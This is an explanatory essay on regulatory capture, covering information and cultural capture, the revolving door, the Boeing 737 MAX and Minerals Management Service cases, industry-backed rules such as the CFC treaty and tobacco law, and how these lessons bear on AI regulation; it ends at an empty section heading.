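Information capture is influence gained by controlling what regulators know or by flooding them with material. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) deals mainly with flooding. It explains that an American agency writing a rule must consider every comment it receives, and that nothing limits how long or technical a comment may be. Letters, meetings, memoranda and legal petitions from a well-funded company can overwhelm a small staff. Environmental and consumer groups have to read the same material to keep up, and many drop out when they run out of money or expertise. The agency then hears only one side. A company can win this way without intending to, even when officials are honest and determined to resist pressure.

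*Rulemaking in the Shade* found that industry participated far more than public interest groups when the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set limits on toxic air pollution from over 100 industries. Before the EPA published a proposed rule, it had an average of 84 informal contacts with industry and 0.7 with public interest groups. Industry then wrote about 81% of the formal comments, and public interest groups wrote 4%. When the agency changed a rule after reading the comments, the changes favoured industry over the public interest by four to one.

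That is still far less lopsided than the comments, where industry outnumbered public interest groups by about twenty to one. Some of the changes presumably corrected real mistakes, since factory owners know more about their chimneys than the EPA does, so the ratio alone doesn't show that the public lost out.

### Seeing things as the industry does

In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, law professor James Kwak (2014) asked why US bank regulators spent most of two decades giving different parts of the financial industry what they wanted. He attributed this partly to cultural capture, which is influence that works through "shared but not explicitly stated understandings about the world". He argues that regulators lean towards the views of people they see as their own kind, as well as those of higher status and those they know socially.

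Experiments outside government support each part of this. In one, people offered more money to players whom the researchers had labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the labels were effectively random. In another, trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than those of other platoons. Kwak also describes a 2010 visit to a large financial company by staff setting up a new consumer protection agency. An executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," but actually worked for the company's regulator.

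Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody can prove that cultural capture decided a policy. Regulators had respectable arguments for deregulating the banks, such as cheaper credit, and people can hold a belief both because their friends do and because the evidence seems good. Nor does a bad result prove that the decision was bad. The theory suggests that an agency will resist capture better if its staff joined for a cause, and Kwak gives the EPA as a likely example. But the air pollution figures suggest that even officials who don't identify with an industry may spend most of their time listening to it.

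### Officials who go to work for the industry

Kwak notes that 148 former employees of US financial regulators registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010. Critics of this "revolving door" worry that officials go easy on companies that might hire them. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) argues that this can happen without an explicit deal, because officials can see whom the industry has hired before. Laws against bribery therefore do little to prevent this.

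The best evidence of harm comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, whose examiners often leave for better-paid jobs at law firms that handle patent applications. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked over a million applications to the examiners who decided them. Examiners who later moved to a law firm had granted 12.6–17.6% more patents to the firm that hired them.

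Examiners were also more generous to other firms in the same postal district as the ones that later hired them, where they might equally have hoped to find work, and to firms near their old university. This pattern is harder to explain if examiners simply went to work for firms whose applications they happened to like. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring. The extra patents also seem to have been worse, since later patents cited them 21–27% less often.

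Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, mostly behaved in the opposite way. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* tracked 336 of them through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. The overall results fit the idea that lawyers who want a good private job fight harder, to show how skilled they are. It found signs of favouritism among lawyers based in Washington and in cases where the defending law firm employed more former SEC lawyers. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected in *Dangerous Liaisons* (2013) that the research covered only a small part of the SEC's work and left out investigations the agency had quietly dropped.

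The difference likely arises because a trial is public and has an opponent and a judge, so a lawyer who goes easy looks incompetent, while hardly anyone notices when a patent examiner is too generous. If so, the risk in AI is greatest in decisions that outsiders can't see, such as how hard to question a developer's private test results. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn against assuming that a ban on such moves would help, because it might deter talented people from joining the government.

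Few people seem to move from some agencies into top positions at large companies. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) reports that 495 of the 6,430 directors and executives at the largest US public companies had worked in government, but few or none had come from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA depended on the industry more directly.

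### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The FAA must approve the design of every new American airliner, but for decades it has let the manufacturers' own engineers do much of the checking. The agency used to appoint these engineers, and they reported to it. Under a newer system, which Boeing joined in 2009, the company picked the engineers and they reported to its managers. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, and a few dozen at the FAA oversaw them.

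Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a new Airbus. The MAX's larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react when MCAS switched on by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. House investigators later found that at least four of the engineers who represented the FAA inside Boeing knew about this, but nobody told the agency.

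In 2016 Boeing changed MCAS, flight-control software on the 737 MAX, so that it could move part of the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6, based on a single sensor. The FAA officials responsible for pilot training didn't know about the change when they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the officials. The company had a strong reason to keep training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training.

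The FAA certified the 737 MAX on 8 March 2017, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). In October 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia after a faulty sensor triggered the plane's MCAS software, and all 189 people on board died. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the crash, according to *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, an audit by the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General.

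But ignorance doesn't explain the FAA's next decision, because in December 2018 its own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed and killed 157 people, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. Regulators then grounded the plane, for 20 months in the United States.

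In September 2020, the Democratic majority on the House Transportation Committee blamed the 737 MAX accidents on Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness, and on "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (House Transportation Committee, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). Republicans on the committee called the report partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

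The inspector general's finding that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process was in one way more worrying, because it suggested that replacing a few bad officials wouldn't have fixed much. Congress changed the process in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the engineers a manufacturer picks, managers are barred from interfering with their work, and the agency must review the assumptions behind a critical new system before it delegates the checking. Manufacturers must also disclose systems that can act without the pilot. Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) reports that the FAA was still short of engineers two months after the change.

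Delegation can't be the whole explanation for the crashes, because flying became much safer while the FAA was delegating. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated that, worldwide, one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, a period that includes both MAX crashes. Better engines, training and accident investigations account for much of this improvement, and nobody knows whether more independent checking would have saved more lives. Aircraft makers also have unusually strong reasons to be careful, because a crash is obvious, it kills their customers' passengers, and the MAX crashes cost Boeing over $20 billion. An AI developer, by contrast, might never find out that its model had helped a stranger commit a crime.

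### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and inspected their rigs. A safety rule that slowed drilling would have reduced the income that made the agency important in Washington. In the 1990s the agency considered requiring companies to have formal safety management systems. The industry objected, its trade association wrote a voluntary guide, and the agency required the systems only after the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010.

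In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general reported on an office near Denver that took royalties as oil and gas, which it then sold. About a third of the staff had taken gifts from the industry, and some had used drugs or had sexual relationships with oil company employees. The office handled revenue for the agency, though, and had little to do with safety.

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing an enormous oil spill. A month later the inspector general's office published a report on safety inspectors in Lake Charles, Louisiana, who had accepted meals and football tickets from companies. One had inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating a job with it, and found no violations. The acting inspector general was most concerned about how easily people moved between the agency and the industry.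 Many of those involved had known one another since childhood, which closely fits Kwak's account of social ties.

The evidence that the agency's inspectors rubber-stamped reports is weaker than the common claim suggests. Third Bit's blog post *Regulatory Capture* repeats that claim and calls the agency "a textbook example." An informant said that companies had filled in inspection forms in pencil for inspectors from the Lake Charles office to trace over in ink, but investigators who went through hundreds of files could not establish fraud. That office also wasn't responsible for the Deepwater Horizon's well.

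The agency's lack of expertise is easier to connect to the disaster. A presidential commission concluded in 2011 that its staff didn't have the training or resources to oversee deepwater drilling. Staff had approved BP's spill plan for the Gulf of Mexico, which included measures to protect walruses, which don't live there. The government split the agency into three so that the people who collected the money no longer ran the inspections. This dealt with the conflict of interest, but the new safety agency still had to learn about deepwater drilling mostly from the companies that did it.

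### The people who check AI models

Governments have begun to hire their own AI experts. In 2023 Britain gave £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. In 2024 the European Commission announced that its AI Office would employ more than 140 people, whose work would also cover law and economics. That same year Congress gave the US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, up to $10 million. Anthropic's proposed framework would begin to cover a company when its annual research spending reached $1 billion, 100 times that amount.

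Some of the institutes' best-known staff came from the companies. Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024, and Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, had both worked at OpenAI. Governments probably had few other places to find people who had trained frontier models. Both men had worked on safety for years, so they may identify with that cause more than with a former employer, but Kwak's argument about social networks still applies to them.

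The British and American institutes have tested unreleased models mainly because developers agreed to let them, which gives the institutes a reason not to antagonize developers. The EU's AI Office avoids that problem because it can demand access, but it still needs staff who can judge whether a test was sound.

### Committees that write the standards

Laws on technology often leave the details to technical standards. A company that follows the official European standards for high-risk AI will be legally presumed to meet the matching requirements of the AI Act. A joint committee of two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, is writing these standards. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported in 2025 that more than half of the committee's members worked for companies or consultancies. Writing the standards takes years of meetings, and companies can pay people to attend.

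Offshore drilling had a similar arrangement. The American Petroleum Institute wrote many of the technical standards that the government adopted, and the presidential commission thought the institute's role as the industry's lobbyist had compromised them. The European AI standards have been late, and the EU gave this as one reason for postponing its high-risk rules. Companies that weren't ready gained from the delay, although committees that work by consensus tend to be slow anyway.

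The European Commission had 13 independent experts draft the code of practice for general-purpose models, and about a thousand participants, including the developers, commented on it. This let companies supply knowledge without controlling the text. Under California's SB 53, by contrast, each developer writes its own safety standard.

### What companies tell officials about AI

AI companies do not appear to be burying regulators in technical material through their public comments. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information. Businesses submitted 709 of them, or 27%, a much smaller share than industry's 81% in the air pollution rules. In comments of the same length, universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many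 sources as businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

Tran and colleagues expected businesses to cite their own work more than other commenters did, but found no reliable difference. Of the 779 commenters, 38 made over half of all self-citations. Of those 38, 13 were civil society groups and 10 were businesses. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone show little sign of information capture.

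Public comments alone give an incomplete picture, because the EPA had most of its revealing contacts with industry before it asked for comments. Counting citations also misses information that only a company has. A developer who describes an unpublished test in one paragraph may influence an official more than a professor who cites fifty sources. Tran and colleagues couldn't measure influence, since many of the proposals never became rules. They cite research on 854 other federal rules, which found that when agencies mentioned a comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time.

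In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), Rachel Leach looked for something closer to cultural capture in six hearings that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach argues that senators absorbed the industry's beliefs that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it and that it embodies American values. In one of the better examples, Sam Altman said that AI might one day help to cure cancer but couldn't yet. At a later hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without Altman's qualification.

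Other examples are less convincing. Leach notes that an executive at the chip company Nvidia and Senator Cory Booker both said the AI genie was out of the bottle. But Booker said it at the first hearing and the executive at the third, so Booker can't have picked it up from that testimony. Leach also writes that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, but her own list places eight of the 21 witnesses clearly in the industry and another five partly or formerly in it. Several of those five were prominent critics of the companies. Senators and executives did share some beliefs, but the hearings can't show who persuaded whom, or whether the beliefs were wrong.

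### Why regulators still need the companies

Companies can reasonably defend their involvement by saying that nobody else knows enough. In a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, which Tran and colleagues also cite, respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. An official who refused to talk to AI developers could easily require a test that doesn't work, or miss a danger that engineers in the industry already know about.

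In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), law professor Gregory Dickinson argues that legislators can't gather the knowledge needed to regulate a fast-moving technology, and that the largest companies will probably shape whatever rules they write. He would therefore mostly leave AI to general laws on matters such as fraud and injury, which judges can apply case by case. This would give the industry fewer chances to write special rules for itself. But a judge in a lawsuit over an AI model would also depend on the developer's records and on expert witnesses, many of them from the industry, and would usually hear the case only after the damage was done.

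The FAA needed to hear more from Boeing about the 737 MAX than it did, so the case is a poor argument for limiting regulators' contact with companies. The FAA also needed enough engineers of its own to notice what it hadn't been told. It could have asked Boeing for the 2012 simulator results at any time, but nobody at the FAA knew about the test. The AI Office's power to demand documents has the same weakness, because the office has to know what to ask for.

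## Why large companies sometimes ask for regulation

Some large companies have asked governments for stricter rules, and critics often take this as proof that the rules would harm someone else. The suspicion is reasonable, because companies rarely spend money to make their own work harder. But a company's support is weaker evidence of such harm if large companies also often support rules that are good for the public.

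Suppose 100 of 200 proposed rules are bad for the public, and large companies support 60 of the bad rules and 40 of the good ones. A rule they support then has a 60% chance of being bad, compared with 50% for a rule picked at random, so their support is only weak evidence that a rule is bad. If they supported 90 of the bad rules and 10 of the good ones, the chance would be 90%. Nobody has measured the real proportions. Results have varied in four industries where the largest companies asked for rules.

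### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle joined a US government council in 1976 to review proposed regulations and expected to teach the regulators some economics. To his surprise, industry representatives didn't always oppose costly rules, and some feared he would get rid of them.

Yandle (1983), in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, explained this using laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited because the laws shut their legal competitors for a day. Politicians could please both groups while talking only about morality.

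The two groups don't have to cooperate or even want the same thing. Yandle wrote in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that a bootlegger would not support a ban on drinking on Sundays, because he wants less competition and has nothing against drinking. Companies that hope to profit from a rule therefore care most about its details. Signs of their influence, according to Yandle, include rules that require a particular technology, stricter limits for new factories than for old ones, and "grandfather clauses", which exempt whatever already exists.

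His best example is a 1977 US law that required new coal-fired power plants to install scrubbers, expensive devices that remove sulphur from smoke. Plants needed them even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Most environmental groups welcomed the law, and so did groups tied to high-sulphur coal in the eastern states, because power companies now had less reason to buy cleaner coal from the West.

Yandle also describes how the timber company Weyerhaeuser gained from rules to protect the northern spotted owl. Weyerhaeuser had employed biologists to look for owl habitat on land it did not own. The company restricted logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, but the rules closed more than five million acres of federal forest to loggers, and the price of timber rose sharply. Weyerhaeuser's profit in the first quarter of 1992 was 81% higher than a year earlier.

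Yandle remarks that once people know the theory, they see bootleggers and Baptists everywhere. This is also the theory's main weakness. As Carpenter and Moss objected to Stigler, almost every rule benefits somebody, so finding a bootlegger doesn't show that a rule is bad. In the owl example, the rule did protect the forest. The same caution is needed when the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, applies the theory to AI safety campaigners and large AI developers.

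### Why a company might want a rule

A company may have several reasons for supporting a rule, and will usually mention only the respectable ones:

- **Shutting out rivals.** The rule may raise competitors' costs by more than its own.
- **One national standard.** A single federal rule is cheaper to follow than fifty state rules, and it can also override states that want something stricter.
- **Public trust.** Customers may be more willing to buy a product that somebody independent has checked.
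- **Careless competitors.** One company's mistake can damage a whole industry. In 2000, a genetically modified maize called StarLink, which US regulators had approved only for animal feed, turned up in taco shells. Food companies recalled hundreds of products, and some foreign buyers avoided American maize whoever had bred the seed.
- **Real concern.** Executives and their scientists may believe that the product is dangerous.

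Only the first reason depends on harming competitors, but a national standard can still harm the public if it is weaker than the state rules it replaces.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

Manufacturers once used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974, two chemists proposed that chlorine from CFCs was destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont owned more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traces how DuPont went from fighting restrictions on CFCs to asking for them.

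At first, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, while it lobbied for a delay of two or three years and warned of the cost to the economy. The United States restricted CFCs in spray cans anyway, but European governments did not. American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market and had more factories than they needed, so they could hardly raise prices. DuPont had identified some substitutes by the late 1970s, but it stopped funding the research in the early 1980s because customers wouldn't pay more for a substitute while CFCs were legal.

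In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year, two DuPont scientists calculated that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tried. In September 1986, the company announced its support for international limits.

DuPont's managers also understood how limits on CFCs would help the business. The company expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the two main CFCs, and few competitors had the skill and money to make them. If customers bought only a third as much at five times the price, revenue would still rise by two-thirds, though the substitutes also cost more to make. *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, a later article in MIT Sloan Management Review, quotes a DuPont manager as saying that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle".

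DuPont still wanted a slow transition, preferably over 20 to 30 years. It supported the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty to halve CFC production by 2000, partly because the alternative was a stricter American law. On 4 March 1988, its chairman told US senators that the evidence did not point to a need for dramatic cuts, according to a Greenpeace report, *Du Pont*. Later that month, an international panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. One of its executives testified that nobody had discussed money that week. Maxwell and Briscoe think this testimony means less than it seems to, because the company had decided in 1986 that its future lay in substitutes.

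The main losers were small producers, especially in developing countries, that couldn't make the new chemicals. Governments had refused to force the large companies to license their technology. Customers paid more, but CFCs were a small part of the price of a refrigerator.

The public gained a great deal. A 2022 scientific assessment for the United Nations projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. The business school INSEAD (2026) credits DuPont's announcement with speeding up the industry's change.

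DuPont's profit doesn't make the treaty a case of capture, because the policy moved towards the public interest. DuPont's earlier success in delaying wider limits is a better candidate for capture, though the science was less certain then and the Reagan administration had its own reasons for opposing more regulation.

DuPont also did not get everything it wanted. Congress taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs and limited some of the substitutes because they too damaged ozone, though less. Electronics manufacturers switched to cleaning circuit boards with water, or stopped cleaning them, instead of waiting for DuPont's new chemicals. The Intercept (2018) reported that, decades later, the DuPont spinoff Chemours asked the EPA to ensure a "level playing field" against much smaller makers of natural refrigerants. Even a company that was right to support one environmental rule may want protection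 from competitors when it asks for the next.

### Philip Morris and the cigarette law

Philip Morris sold 50.4% of the cigarettes in the United States at the end of 2008, according to the Washington Examiner's *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat ‘tobacco industry’*. It had spent years supporting bills to let the FDA regulate tobacco, and Congress passed one in June 2009. Several large health organisations also campaigned for the law. Lorillard, the third-largest manufacturer, called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", after Philip Morris's main brand, CBS News reported in *Tobacco Bill's Big Winner*.

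The law has a grandfather clause of the kind Yandle warned about. Companies generally need the FDA's permission to sell a new tobacco product, but not one that was already on the market on 15 February 2007, the day sponsors introduced an earlier version of the bill. Marlboro could therefore stay on sale without anyone showing that it was good for public health, while a less harmful product invented later would have to pass a review. Companies can avoid the full review by showing that a new product is substantially equivalent to an old one, which helps copies of existing cigarettes more than alternatives to them. Limits on advertising also do the least harm to well-known brands.

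*Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) lists what each side got. The FDA gained the power to order less nicotine in cigarettes, but not to eliminate it or ban cigarettes. Congress required larger warnings, restricted marketing to young people and banned many flavourings, but not menthol. States regained the power to restrict tobacco advertising but lost the power to set their own product standards. The industry also got three non-voting seats on the FDA's scientific advisory committee.

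Glantz and colleagues are strong critics of the industry, but they worked from its internal documents, which show that Philip Morris wanted more than market share. In 1996 the company began an 11-year plan to restore its reputation, and a 1998 legal paper proposed making the government responsible for keeping smokers informed of the risks. Glantz and colleagues read this as an attempt to shift legal liability away from the company. According to the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2005), the company's own market research found that 63% of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe that cigarettes can be safe. To gain public trust, a cigarette company may want regulation that works directly against public health.

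The tobacco industry had benefited from an apparent defeat before. After cigarette advertisements ended on American television and radio in the early 1970s, broadcasters no longer had to balance them with free anti-smoking messages. Glantz and colleagues argue that these messages had influenced people more than the advertisements had.

Smoking among American adults fell from about 21% in 2009 to about 12% in 2022. But it was already falling, and taxes, smoke-free workplaces and vaping probably contributed, so it's hard to say how much of the decline the law caused.

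### Small vaping companies and the 2007 date

The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has noted that no e-cigarettes were on sale in the United States on 15 February 2007. The exemption for products on sale on that date therefore did not help e-cigarette makers when the FDA extended the law to their products in 2016. The agency estimated that an application for one e-liquid would cost between $181,686 and $2,014,120. At the lower figure, a small company with 20 flavours would have to spend $3.6 million, unless it could reuse some of the work across applications. The FDA expected many companies to leave the market as a result.

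Several small manufacturers sued over the FDA's later rule on applications, saying the agency had ignored the rule's effect on small businesses. Judge Summerhays (2026) ruled against them for the Fifth Circuit in *Kealani Distribution, L.L.C. v. Food & Drug Administration*, partly because Congress, not the agency, had required applicants to report everything they knew about health risks.

Companies had sought authorisation for about 4.8 million products by a court-ordered deadline in September 2020. By May 2026, the FDA (2026) listed 45 authorised products from five manufacturers. Only one of the five, Glas, has never had ties to the tobacco industry, according to the trade site Vaping360. The number of applications overstates the number of serious attempts, since one company later applied for more than 17 million products, but independent companies still did very badly.

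The incumbents didn't win the market either. Unauthorised e-cigarettes dominate it, according to *The majority of e-cigarettes on the market are illegal* (2026), by the anti-smoking group Truth Initiative. Most are cheap, flavoured and disposable. The approval rule has therefore been hardest on small companies that obeyed it, and has failed to keep many untested products away from teenagers.

Altria, which owns Philip Morris USA, now complains about the system too. Two of its subsidiaries and several retailers sued the FDA in September 2026. According to the complaint, Helix Innovations (2026), some of the subsidiaries' applications have waited more than 2,270 days, although the law allows 180. The plaintiffs want to sell these products, so they have a reason to blame the agency rather than their applications. In May 2026 the FDA said it would tolerate certain e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches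 while it considered their applications. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2026) sued to stop this policy, arguing that it could let thousands of products that appeal to young people stay on sale without the approval the law requires.

Philip Morris is very unlikely to have planned the damage to vaping companies when it helped negotiate the law, because e-cigarettes were almost unknown in America at the time. In 2016 the New York Times reported that its parent company, Altria, had drafted a bill to change the law's cutoff date for e-cigarettes, which Altria was by then selling itself. But the date protected established cigarette brands from the start, and that was clear from the law's text.

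### Toys after Mattel's recalls

In 2007 Mattel, the largest American toy company, recalled about two million toys because their paint contained too much lead, and millions more because they had small magnets that children could swallow. Frightened parents could not easily tell which toys were safe. To win back the public's trust, the largest toy companies asked the government to require safety testing for every toy sold in the country. Consumer groups also wanted strict rules.

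The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008, which Mattel's recalls had helped to cause, passed almost unanimously. It set much lower limits for lead, restricted certain chemicals in plastics, and required companies to have an independent laboratory test their children's products. A company could use its own laboratory if regulators were satisfied that it would protect consumers at least as well and that managers couldn't influence the results. In 2009 regulators approved seven of Mattel's laboratories. Mattel could then test its own toys, while small toymakers without laboratories had to pay for outside testing, even if they had never sold a dangerous toy.

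Testing is a fixed cost for each design. A $500 test adds $5 to the price of each toy in a batch of 100, but only a twentieth of a cent if the company makes a million. Small toy makers formed the Handmade Toy Alliance to campaign for changes. Regulators postponed many of the testing requirements, and in 2011 Congress exempted companies with annual sales of $1 million or less from some of the independent tests, for products they made no more than 7,500 of. These companies still had to meet the limits on lead and other chemicals, and pay for outside tests for the most serious hazards, such as lead paint.

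American regulators announced 172 toy recalls in fiscal year 2008 and 34 in 2011. Recalls for lead fell from 19 to 4. Some of the drop would probably have happened anyway, because toy companies had learned from Mattel's recalls to watch their suppliers. But the law still seems to have protected children, and the 2011 amendment shows that Congress could remove much of the burden on small companies while keeping the safety limits.

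### Monsanto and modified crops

Late in 1986, executives from the chemical company Monsanto visited Vice President George Bush to ask for regulation of genetically modified crops, the New York Times reported in 2001. Monsanto had no modified crops to sell yet, but opponents had gone to court to stop early field tests of modified organisms, and the executives believed the public wouldn't accept the crops unless the government had checked them.

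The government had published a plan that June dividing the work among the Department of Agriculture, the EPA and the FDA, with no exemption for Monsanto or any other company. Henry Miller, who was in charge of biotechnology at the FDA in the early 1990s, later argued that large agricultural companies had welcomed unnecessary rules because the rules kept small competitors out. A start-up called Calgene nevertheless reached the market first, with a slow-ripening tomato in 1994. Monsanto bought Calgene a few years later.

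Monsanto seems to have wanted enough regulation to reassure customers, but not so much that it would delay sales. In 1992 the FDA decided that most genetically modified foods wouldn't need its formal approval and that companies could consult it voluntarily, which suited Monsanto.

Getting a crop through the whole system was still expensive. Using companies' own figures, Nicholas Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues estimated in 2007 that a company spent between $6 million and $15 million to meet the regulatory requirements for a new type of modified maize, including those of importing countries. If a company spends $15 million on approval and farmers plant the crop on 30 million acres, the cost is 50 cents an acre. For a vegetable that farmers grow on 30,000 acres, it is $500 an acre. This helps explain why companies have concentrated on a few huge crops, and why universities have brought so few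 modified crops to market. One exception is a virus-resistant papaya, which Hawaiian farmers began planting in 1998.

The seed market has become very concentrated. According to the Department of Agriculture, two companies, Bayer and Corteva, sold more than half of the maize, soybean and cotton seed in the United States from 2018 to 2020. Approval costs probably contributed, but there were other causes:

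- American courts and officials allowed patents on living organisms from 1980 and on plants from 1985, so companies could stop competitors from using their genes and farmers from saving patented seed.
- Monsanto bought one seed company after another before Bayer bought Monsanto itself in 2018.
- A few companies already dominated maize seed before anyone had modified it.

Vegetable seed also became more concentrated, although hardly any of it is modified, which suggests that approval costs are not the main explanation.

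It's hard to say what the public gained. A 2016 review by the US National Academies of Sciences found no evidence that foods from modified crops were less safe than other foods. The checks may have kept out dangerous crops, or there may have been few to find.

### Dates, exemptions and testing rights

| Rule | Large company in favour | Who lost | What the public gained | Important details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
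| CFC treaty | DuPont, from 1986 | Small chemical producers | A recovering ozone layer | Limits applied to DuPont's own CFCs; no compulsory licences for substitutes |
| Tobacco law | Philip Morris | Rival cigarette makers, then small vaping companies | Marketing limits and FDA powers; effect on smoking unclear | Products on sale on 15 February 2007 stay without approval |
| Toy safety law | Mattel and other large toy makers | Small toy makers, until Congress eased the rules | Less lead in toys | Companies may test in their own approved laboratories; no small-company exemption until 2011 |
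| Rules on modified crops | Monsanto | Universities and developers of minor crops | Unclear | No exemption for existing companies; cost per crop the same for small markets |

Each of the four rules had the support of the largest company in its market. One helped solve a global environmental problem, one probably made children safer, one protected the most harmful product in its market from new alternatives, and the value of the fourth is still uncertain. Four famous cases are too few to calculate how often incumbents support good rules, but they show that an incumbent's support doesn't prove a rule is good or bad. Opposition from smaller companies doesn't prove it either. Lorillard was right about the tobacco law's effect on competition, but it was also a cigarette company that wanted to avoid regulation.

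The details of the rules were more informative. In 2009, anyone reading the tobacco law could see that it exempted existing cigarettes from a review that new products had to pass. The 2008 toy law likewise allowed in-house testing, which helps only companies that have a laboratory. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, limited the product DuPont was already selling. A company that accepts limits on its main product is at least giving something up for whatever it hopes to gain.

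Some effects of a rule can't be predicted from its text. Nobody could have learned from the Montreal Protocol that substitutes would sell for five times as much as CFCs, or from the 1986 plan for genetically modified crops that approval would cost millions of dollars. The cutoff date in the 2009 Tobacco Control Act seemed likely to affect mainly cigarettes, but it did the most damage to the e-cigarette industry, which hardly existed when Congress chose the date.

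A company's reaction to an amendment can reveal more about its motives than its support for the original rule. If Congress had required old cigarettes to pass the same review as new ones in 2009, the public would have had more protection and Philip Morris would have lost its advantage. A company that supports a rule for safety reasons should be able to accept such a change or explain why it would make people less safe.

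## How AI companies have worked to weaken, delay or override rules

Companies can also capture policy by keeping rules weak, delaying them or preventing them. Callander (2025) argues in *Regulating AI* that the makers of a new technology have an advantage in this because they become harder to regulate the longer a government waits.

### A race between learning and political power

Governments struggle to write good rules for a new technology until they know what harm it does, and they learn this mostly by watching people use it. But an industry grows as more people use its products, and a bigger industry can block rules more easily. Steven Callander, who teaches at Stanford's business school, calls this a race. He says an industry's political power depends on how many voters work for it or rely on it, where those voters live, how much the public likes it and how much money it has. He cites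 the cryptocurrency industry, the largest political contributor in the 2024 US elections, as a warning.

The numbers in this example are invented, because Callander makes the argument in words. Suppose an industry's revenue doubles every year. Legislators learn a little more with each doubling, and they need 60 points of knowledge out of 100 to write a law that works. The industry's political power grows in proportion to its revenue, and at 50 points of power it can block any law.

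| Year | Industry revenue | Legislators' knowledge | Industry's power | Can legislators act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 billion | 20 | 5 | No, they know too little |
| 1 | $20 billion | 35 | 10 | No, they know too little |
| 2 | $40 billion | 50 | 20 | No, they know too little |
| 3 | $80 billion | 65 | 40 | Yes |
| 4 | $160 billion | 80 | 80 | No, the industry can block them |

If both scores rise smoothly between the yearly figures, legislators have about eight months to act. If the industry had twice as much power at every stage, it would reach 50 points before legislators had learned enough, and they would never get a chance to act. Slowing the industry down wouldn't help, because legislators would learn more slowly too. They would need another way to learn, such as laboratory tests or incident reports.

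The race is this bleak only under strong assumptions. One is that legislators want what is good for the public, and another is that they must understand a harm before they can do anything useful about it. But a law like California's SB 53, which mainly requires companies to disclose information, takes less knowledge to write and produces more of it. A third assumption is that the industry's power keeps rising with its revenue, though people may come to dislike a product as it spreads. The last is that the companies all want the same thing. Callander's best case is an industry whose companies compete in politics as well as in the market, because each then has a reason to tell legislators what the others leave out.

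### Mapping the industry's influence

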